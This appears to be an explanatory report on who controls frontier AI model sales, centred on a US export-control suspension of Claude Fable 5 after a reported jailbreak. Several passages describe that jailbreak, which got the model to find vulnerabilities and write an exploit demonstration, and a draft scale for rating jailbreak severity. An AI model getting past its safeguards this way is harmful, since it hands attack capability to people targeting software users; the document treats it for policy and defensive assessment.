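# Who controls where and how frontier AI models are sold: governments, cloud platforms, enterprise buyers and security bodies

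## Who has to say yes before a customer can use a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains the model, producing a file of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it. Most customers never hold a copy. They buy access instead, sending text, called a prompt, to a data centre that another company runs and receiving the model's answer. The developer is one of several parties that can withhold this access.

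Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a useful example because several of the parties with power over its sale used that power within days. The developer decides first whether to sell a model and to whom. Anthropic had disclosed a model called Mythos on April 7 but declined to release it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. On June 9 it put Fable 5 on general sale. AWS (2026) described a companion product, Mythos 5, as the same model without the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests), available only to a small group of customers.

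A government may object before or after a launch, and in this case the US government objected three days after. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21pm on June 12 to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic temporarily switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

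Many large customers buy access to frontier models through a cloud platform rather than directly from the developer. The platform is a company that runs models in its data centres and sells access to them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best known. Businesses often prefer to buy this way because they have already committed to spending a certain sum with the platform. When OpenAI (2026) announced that Oracle's customers could put existing cloud credits towards its models, it advertised that they could do so "without creating a new purchasing path".

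Some buyers also need a security body to clear the service that runs the model. A US federal agency may require a service with a high-level authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services. The military has its own scale of "impact levels", where IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified work. The clearance applies to the service, so these customers may be unable to use a model that is already on general sale.

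The last people who have to say yes are the buyer's own lawyers, security staff and risk officers. InfoQ noted that Anthropic requires prompts to Fable 5 and its answers to be kept for 30 days, and that Microsoft removed the model from its own employees' Copilot menu because of that rule while continuing to sell it to customers. InfoQ (2026) also quoted a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Claude models through Microsoft's catalogue because Anthropic remains the data processor and there is no European processing zone. This is a single anonymous comment, but the arrangement it objects to is real. Even buyers who eventually agree may take a while. The security analysts at Securosis complained that new data terms bring in lawyers and compliance staff, who "tend to take their time on these matters".

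### The routes to market

Which of these parties matters most depends on how the customer buys. In a direct sale, the developer keeps the weights, runs the model and receives the prompts, though its contract may limit what it does with them. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), for example, OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep prompts or answers after processing. The developer can also refuse customers. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

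When a cloud platform offers a model in its catalogue, the platform runs the model instead of the developer. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's catalogue, the developer delivers the model and AWS copies the software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore see neither Bedrock's logs nor customers' prompts. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so for those models AWS stores the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may read them itself, without passing them to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* adds that the customer must switch this storage on. Bedrock refuses requests to these models if the customer has chosen zero retention. Anthropic cannot enter the accounts, so it presumably needs AWS to act if it wants to turn a model off, under whatever contract the two have.

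A service that the developer runs but a cloud bills for can be hard to tell apart on an invoice from one the cloud runs itself. AWS opened a service of the first kind, Claude Platform on AWS, on May 11 (AWS, 2026). The customer signs in with AWS credentials and pays AWS, but Anthropic operates the service and sets the usage limits, and AWS warns that prompts go to Anthropic "in a location of Anthropic's choosing". New models arrive there the same day Anthropic releases them directly, whereas Bedrock has its own release schedule, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Microsoft's catalogue, Foundry, works similarly despite its Microsoft branding. Microsoft bills the customer, and Anthropic runs the models on either Azure's hardware or its own. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as available on Azure's hardware, so the Fable models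 run on Anthropic's.

Government cloud regions are separate data centres that a cloud platform runs for public-sector work. Anthropic directs buyers who need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5 to Bedrock, which AWS operates. The developer has even less control on classified networks. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday reported the related claim that the company cannot manipulate Claude there. Anthropic had a strong incentive to emphasise its lack of control because it was fighting the Pentagon's finding that it is a supply-chain risk. But the claim is consistent with AWS's description of Bedrock, where the developer has no access even to the ordinary commercial service.

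A customer can also have the model installed on its own premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions for Google's Gemini models. One is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies. In the other, the customer provides the hardware and Google manages the software. This affects control because a vendor that manages the software keeps a connection to the customer's site. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network.

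Finally, some developers publish their weights and cannot recall the copies afterwards. When a customer hosts R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it runs independently of DeepSeek's data-collection systems, and an AWS administrator's controls on the catalogue version do not apply to copies that staff import or run on rented machines, as described in AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization*.

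The table sets the routes side by side. The last column is partly an inference from who operates what.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the data | Who can switch access off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | Developer | Developer, within its retention terms | Developer |
| Cloud catalogue (Amazon Bedrock) | Cloud platform | Cloud platform | Cloud platform; developer only through its contract |
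| Developer's service billed through a cloud | Developer, on its own or the cloud's hardware | Developer | Developer; cloud platform through sign-in and billing |
| Government cloud region | Cloud platform | Cloud platform and the agency | Cloud platform and the agency |
| Customer's premises | A copy sits on the customer's site | Customer | Customer; also the vendor, if it manages the software |
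| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

### Four kinds of power

A party has leverage when it can change another party's decision because a refusal would hurt the other party more than it would hurt the one asking. A company's "power" over AI sales can mean at least four different abilities.

A party with the power to block can stop a sale even if the others want it. The Commerce Department used this power on June 12. A cloud platform's power is more limited, because it can remove a model from its own catalogue but cannot prevent the developer from selling it elsewhere.

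The power to set conditions lets a sale go ahead on stated terms, as with Anthropic's 30-day rule. It depends on the implied threat of refusal, and a condition can come close to a block. Commerce's order, read literally, set a condition that excluded foreign nationals, but Anthropic responded by taking the models away from Americans too.

Most customers can only walk away, which leaves the product on sale to everyone else. Still, if enough customers leave, or a developer fears they will, that may influence the developer. Anthropic conceded that its retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". In August 2026 it announced a revision for the autumn. It-daily reported that the revision would keep the 30-day retention period but change where the data is stored and who controls it.

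Anyone who can report a problem to a party that can block a model has the power to inform. Amazon's security team reportedly told the White House about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, in Fable 5, and the directive followed, according to InfoQ. If that account is right, Amazon's report had a wider effect than removing Fable 5 from Bedrock would have had, because the directive ended customers' access through every route.

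### Dependence and outside options

To compare these powers it helps to have a theory of where leverage comes from. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to treating power as an attribute of a person or group. It belongs to a relation, he argued, and the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

Pab = Dba

B depends more on A the more it wants what A controls, and less the more easily it can get those things elsewhere. Since B normally has something A wants too, power runs in both directions, and A's advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A (Pab − Pba). Even when the difference is zero, two companies can exert a great deal of control over each other if a break would badly hurt both.

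Emerson described four ways an unequal relationship can move back towards balance. The weaker side can want less or find other sources, or the stronger side can want more from the weaker one or lose its own alternatives. GeekWire reported that OpenAI's models appeared on Bedrock less than 24 hours after OpenAI's exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft ended. This is a clear example of finding other sources. Emerson distinguished these moves from "cost reduction", which makes a demand less painful for the weaker side to meet but leaves it no better able to refuse the next one. Anthropic's August plan looks to be mostly cost reduction, since customers would still face the 30 days.

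In bargaining economics, a party's outside option is what it can fall back on if there is no deal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that a better outside option improves the deal only if the bargainer would really go elsewhere. Their experiment favoured this prediction over the conventional one, that any improvement in the option improves the deal. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* treats the option as a floor, which constrains the outcome when the option is good and has no effect when it is poor. Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* states the principle for a seller facing two buyers, one who values the good at h and another who values it at a lower figure, l. If everyone is patient, the seller gets h/2 or l, whichever is greater.

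### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out running costs. A developer sells $100 million of access a year through one cloud, which keeps $20 million as its fee and passes on $80 million. If the two companies stop working together, some customers follow the developer to a second cloud, which also charges 20%. The others stay on the first cloud and spend the same amount on a rival model, and the first cloud earns its usual fee on those sales.

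| | 20% of customers follow | 80% of customers follow |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's income after the break | $16 million | $64 million |
| Developer's loss | $64 million | $16 million |
| First cloud's fees after the break | $16 million | $4 million |
| First cloud's loss | $4 million | $16 million |

If only 20% of customers would follow the developer, a break costs the developer sixteen times what it costs the cloud, and the developer will probably accept most of the cloud's demands. More generally, if a share f of customers would follow, the developer loses 80(1 − f) million and the cloud loses 20f million, so their losses are equal when 80% follow. The developer needs such a large share to follow because the cloud has only its fee at stake.

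That changes if departing customers take other business with them. Suppose the cloud also loses 10 cents of profit on services such as storage and databases for each dollar of model spending that leaves. It then loses $6 million in the first case and $24 million in the second. The developer now has the advantage at 80%, and the break-even share drops to about 73%.

The floor also changes. If 20% would follow, the developer is better off staying for anything above $16 million a year, so a threat to leave over a modest fee increase is not believable. If 80% would follow, the floor is $64 million. If the two companies were dividing the $100 million from scratch, Abreu and Manea's formula would give the developer $50 million in the first case and $64 million in the second. A rise from 20% to 60% would not change the formula's result, because the fallback would be worth $48 million, still less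 than $50 million. These results call for caution, because Abreu and Manea also show that the same bargaining game has other equilibria, with prices anywhere from half the high value to all of it, and sometimes with costly delay.

The example also leaves out how much $100 million matters to each company. Anthropic's annual revenue rate reportedly passed $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). A developer of that size could lose the whole $100 million with little effect, so its dependence, in Emerson's terms, would be slight whatever share of customers followed.

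It is hard to say how large the share is in practice. Staff get used to a particular model, which ties customers to its developer. When the Pentagon ordered Claude off its classified networks, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping the model would take minutes and retraining people much longer. Spending commitments, security clearances and completed legal reviews tie customers to the cloud. In April 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that his customers' applications and data were in AWS and yet "we've forced them" to go elsewhere for OpenAI's models, GeekWire reported. He was launching a product and had reason to stress the demand for it. Still, the remark suggests that some customers will follow a developer for the model alone and keep everything else with their existing cloud, which would mean a higher f in the example and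 a smaller loss of other business for the cloud.

Claude is available through AWS by two routes that draw on separate pools of computing capacity, and Anthropic tells customers that they can switch between them if one fails. A bank that insists on AWS as its sole data processor cannot make this switch. Info-Tech Research Group advises buyers to test fallback providers on real work before they need one.

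All of these calculations assume that customers have a second route to the model. In June the Commerce Department's order covered the models themselves, whoever sold them, and no customer could get Fable 5 from another seller while Anthropic kept it switched off.

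## Can a government take a frontier model off the market?

The US government took Fable 5 off the market with a private letter to one company, three days after the model went on sale. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt an AI model already in wide public use. Fable 5 came back on July 1 because Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached an agreement, but Commerce kept the right to impose the controls again.

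### Three days on sale

Anthropic had some reason to think that the government accepted the launch, though the two accounts supporting this come from people close to the company. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported one source's claim that Anthropic had told officials several times about the June 9 release and that nobody objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported another's claim that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved it.

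Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. Under a programme named Project Glasswing, Anthropic had been giving Mythos, its restricted model, to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 such organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. It cites a Washington Post report that officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. According to the same Post report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

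Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including other developers'. Two sources familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

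Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models through its own cloud, which put it in an odd position. It is hard to tell how much its warning mattered. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the matter. Amazon's report probably gave officials an occasion to do something some of them already wanted to do.

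On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic kept them up. The written order arrived at 5:21pm, and by about 10pm both models were offline. On this timeline, the 90-minute deadline passed almost three hours before the written order came, though some later accounts treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with that order. Anthropic could legally refuse the 1pm request, but refusing the written order could lead to prosecution.

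### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The order relied on a chain of rules that Congress and the Commerce Department wrote with goods, software and technical know-how in mind.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require licences for exports of civilian products and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.
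2. BIS normally puts an item on a public control list. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have listed model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, so the list offered no obvious entry for Fable 5.
3. BIS can avoid the list by sending an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a stated activity. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).
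4. A letter needs a legal ground, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two. One is a provision of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
5. The requirement extended to deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

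Formally, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban. He told Anthropic that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before giving foreign nationals access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But the requirement was already in force that Friday evening, and Anthropic had no licence.

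The order was so disruptive mainly because of the deemed-export rule, which extended it to foreigners in the United States. If the order had covered only people abroad, Anthropic could have tried to block foreign connections, as it says it already does for China, and keep its American service running. Instead, it needed to know each user's nationality as well as their location. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Any answer to a user whose nationality it didn't know might have been an unlicensed export, so the safe course was to cut off access for all users.

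Business customers could not easily solve this problem for Anthropic. A company may know its employees' nationalities, but its software may send requests to a model automatically, so a foreign employee can use Fable 5 without logging in to an Anthropic product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for these automatic connections and to check whether any of their tools adopted the newest model by default. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, so most customers still had a weaker substitute from the same developer.

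### Is using a model an export?

The main legal difficulty for Commerce is that customers receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the weights, the answers and access to the running model separately, and found the order "plausible" overall.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers and hardly any customers. The model's answers are a harder case. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein points out that this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed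 about whether they could.

Commerce's case is weakest on remote access. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export, and companies have relied on these opinions ever since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this authority, although Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already has.

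Commerce could reply that access to a model lets a rival copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument unconvincing. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not "release" it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct from it the source code that programmers write. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

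The military-intelligence ground also fits the order poorly, because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using this ground to impose a worldwide requirement.

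Commerce's procedure is also in question. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act prescribes before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler answered only part of this in his July testimony. He said that the order had no interagency review and needed none, because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He may be right about such letters in general, but Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology provision, which has its own procedure. An expert told Dawn that Commerce had never used that power before.

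Free speech is a further objection, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, raised this point with Herrera and Nolan and concluded that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The regulations also exempt software that its owner has already disseminated widely, which could plausibly cover Anthropic, according to Harvard Law Review. But this defense would be in tension with the main argument, because Anthropic would have to maintain both that its users never received the model and that it had already disseminated the model widely.

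The models returned before any court had to decide these questions. Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

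The order seems defensible where it kept foreign employees away from the weights and doubtful where it kept ordinary users away from the service. Those doubts did not help Anthropic on June 12, because a lawsuit takes weeks at least, and the company would have risked criminal penalties for every day it kept Fable 5 on sale in the meantime. It was also preparing to list its shares, and open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the listing (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A government can therefore take a model off the market for some time even if its legal authority is weak, as long as the developer is within its reach and would rather comply than take the legal risk.

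### How serious was the jailbreak?

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported Sacks' view that any bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

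Anthropic disputes that the finding justified withdrawing Fable 5, though it does not appear to dispute that it kept the model on sale after officials asked it not to. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

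Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts gave it some support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, although it is unclear how many had seen the report.

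The tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing out of Fable 5 that an attacker could not have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have produced. That second question matters because Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. An administration official gave Axios a similar reason for leaving other companies' models alone, saying that none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more worrying than a large one in a weaker model's. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

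The government's evaluation might settle the question, but Kessler described no findings from it in the testimony that S&P Global reported. He said such assessments were the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department treated as inadequate in its export-control order.

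The White House may also have been concerned about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had already gained access, but the outlet could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

### What it took to get Fable 5 back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the first talks ended without agreement. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of over 100 approved US companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. He also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

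The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the problem was identifying users, because Commerce could vet a hundred or so organisations by name but could not vet the public. It also suggests that the original order could have been narrower, since naming organisations and letting their foreign staff use the model removed the need to check anyone's nationality.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer, though Anthropic promised to restore it there "as quickly as possible".

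In return, Anthropic changed the product and made several promises:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Fable 5 users see a notice when this happens, and Opus 4.8 answers instead.
- It will give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and will assign its own technical staff to work with them.
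- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing capacity for government testing.
- It is creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has invited outside researchers to submit their findings.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

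It is unclear how much of this was a concession, since Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The new classifier is the clearest burden, and it falls partly on customers.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 summarises Anthropic's commitments, which are to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the requirement back and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also offers customers no protection.

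Commerce thus replaced the block with a set of conditions, but could still reimpose it. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. "Approve" is an odd word to use, because the government's June 2 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

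### A scale for jailbreaks

One problem in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores.

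| Measure | What it assesses | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
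| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, no quick fix exists or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.

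Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model discover it then, when no other tool could, the finding would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain and so rate CJS-0. The draft therefore includes the argument that did not persuade officials on June 12. The argument is sensible, because a jailbreak does little harm if it gives attackers only what they already have. But the result depends on who runs the comparison, and on whether they consider only what the finder produced or also what a more skilled person could produce with the same technique. The draft names no level at which a developer should withdraw its model or a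 government should order it to. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

### Could Commerce do it again?

Commerce does not appear to have used this power against another model since June. This is weak evidence of restraint, because "is informed" letters are private and the public learned of this one from Anthropic.

The power works only on a developer that is subject to US law and still controls its weights. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, but the government could not have used this power to remove it from computers in China. Isaac Harris, who directs the Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would treat Chinese models in the US market that were equally dangerous and had fewer safeguards. Using the power also has drawbacks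 for the government. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could shake confidence in American AI companies, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers may become less open with officials about what their models can do. That loss of openness could be serious, because the government depends on developers and their partners to learn about many of these problems.

Still, Commerce may not need to send many more letters. Kessler told the House committee that developers who skip the voluntary process in the June 2 executive order now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

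## Who decides which customers get a new model first?

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group of trusted partners first and opens it to other customers later, sometimes with fewer abilities. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5.6. The partners can gain a commercial advantage, because they may have a better model than their competitors for weeks. Until the summer of 2026, developers mostly chose the partners themselves. US officials now have a say, under an executive order that calls the arrangement voluntary.

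### Project Glasswing

The usual reason for staging a release is cybersecurity. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair software. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for a Windows vulnerability that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Many companies take far longer to install a patch. If defenders get the model first, they can fix some flaws before attackers have the same tool.

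Anthropic followed this reasoning with Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, attributes the limited release to a large increase in capabilities. The release, called Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with 12 launch partners and about 40 other organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in 15 countries. CyberScoop reported that the model had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

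Anthropic seems to have chosen the new partners mainly by how much damage an attack on their products could do. For most of them, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic did not publish the list, but the Financial Times reported that it included Samsung, NATO, the identity-software company Okta and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

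The US government had taken part in discussions about the expansion, but it and Anthropic evidently had different ideas about who would make the final decision. Officials had approved 111 organisations and Anthropic added roughly 50, for a total of about 160. These may be largely the same as the 150 organisations that Anthropic announced, but the published counts aren't enough to confirm this. Anthropic reportedly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request.

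The June export-control order gave officials much more power over who got access. Four days after Commerce let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about access for the rest of the Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

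### What the June 2 order says

The government already had a way to see models early through CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, which has agreements with developers to test models before their public launch. After concerns arose about Mythos, CAISI signed new agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*. CAISI also tests versions without their usual safeguards to learn what a model could do for someone who got past them.

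In early May the White House was considering a more formal role. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump planned to sign an order that month but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order he signed on June 2 cut the government's preview period from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called this change a minor win for the industry and the order otherwise much like the earlier drafts.

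Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with defending government networks. The provisions that affect who gets a model first are in its third section, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process.

1. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting other officials.
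2. Developers may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The framework must protect their confidential information and intellectual property.
4. Developers may "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners.
5. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

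The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. An ordinary customer may therefore wait through the government's review and then through the partners' head start, whose length the order does not limit. The fourth provision also does not specify who decides when the developer and the government disagree about a partner, as they did over Glasswing.

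The bar on mandatory licensing only prevents officials from relying on this section of the order to require a licence. The order preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce used export-control law against Fable 5 ten days later. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a statute anyway. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that the order still creates one thing a mandatory scheme would need, a government benchmark for deciding which models are dangerous.

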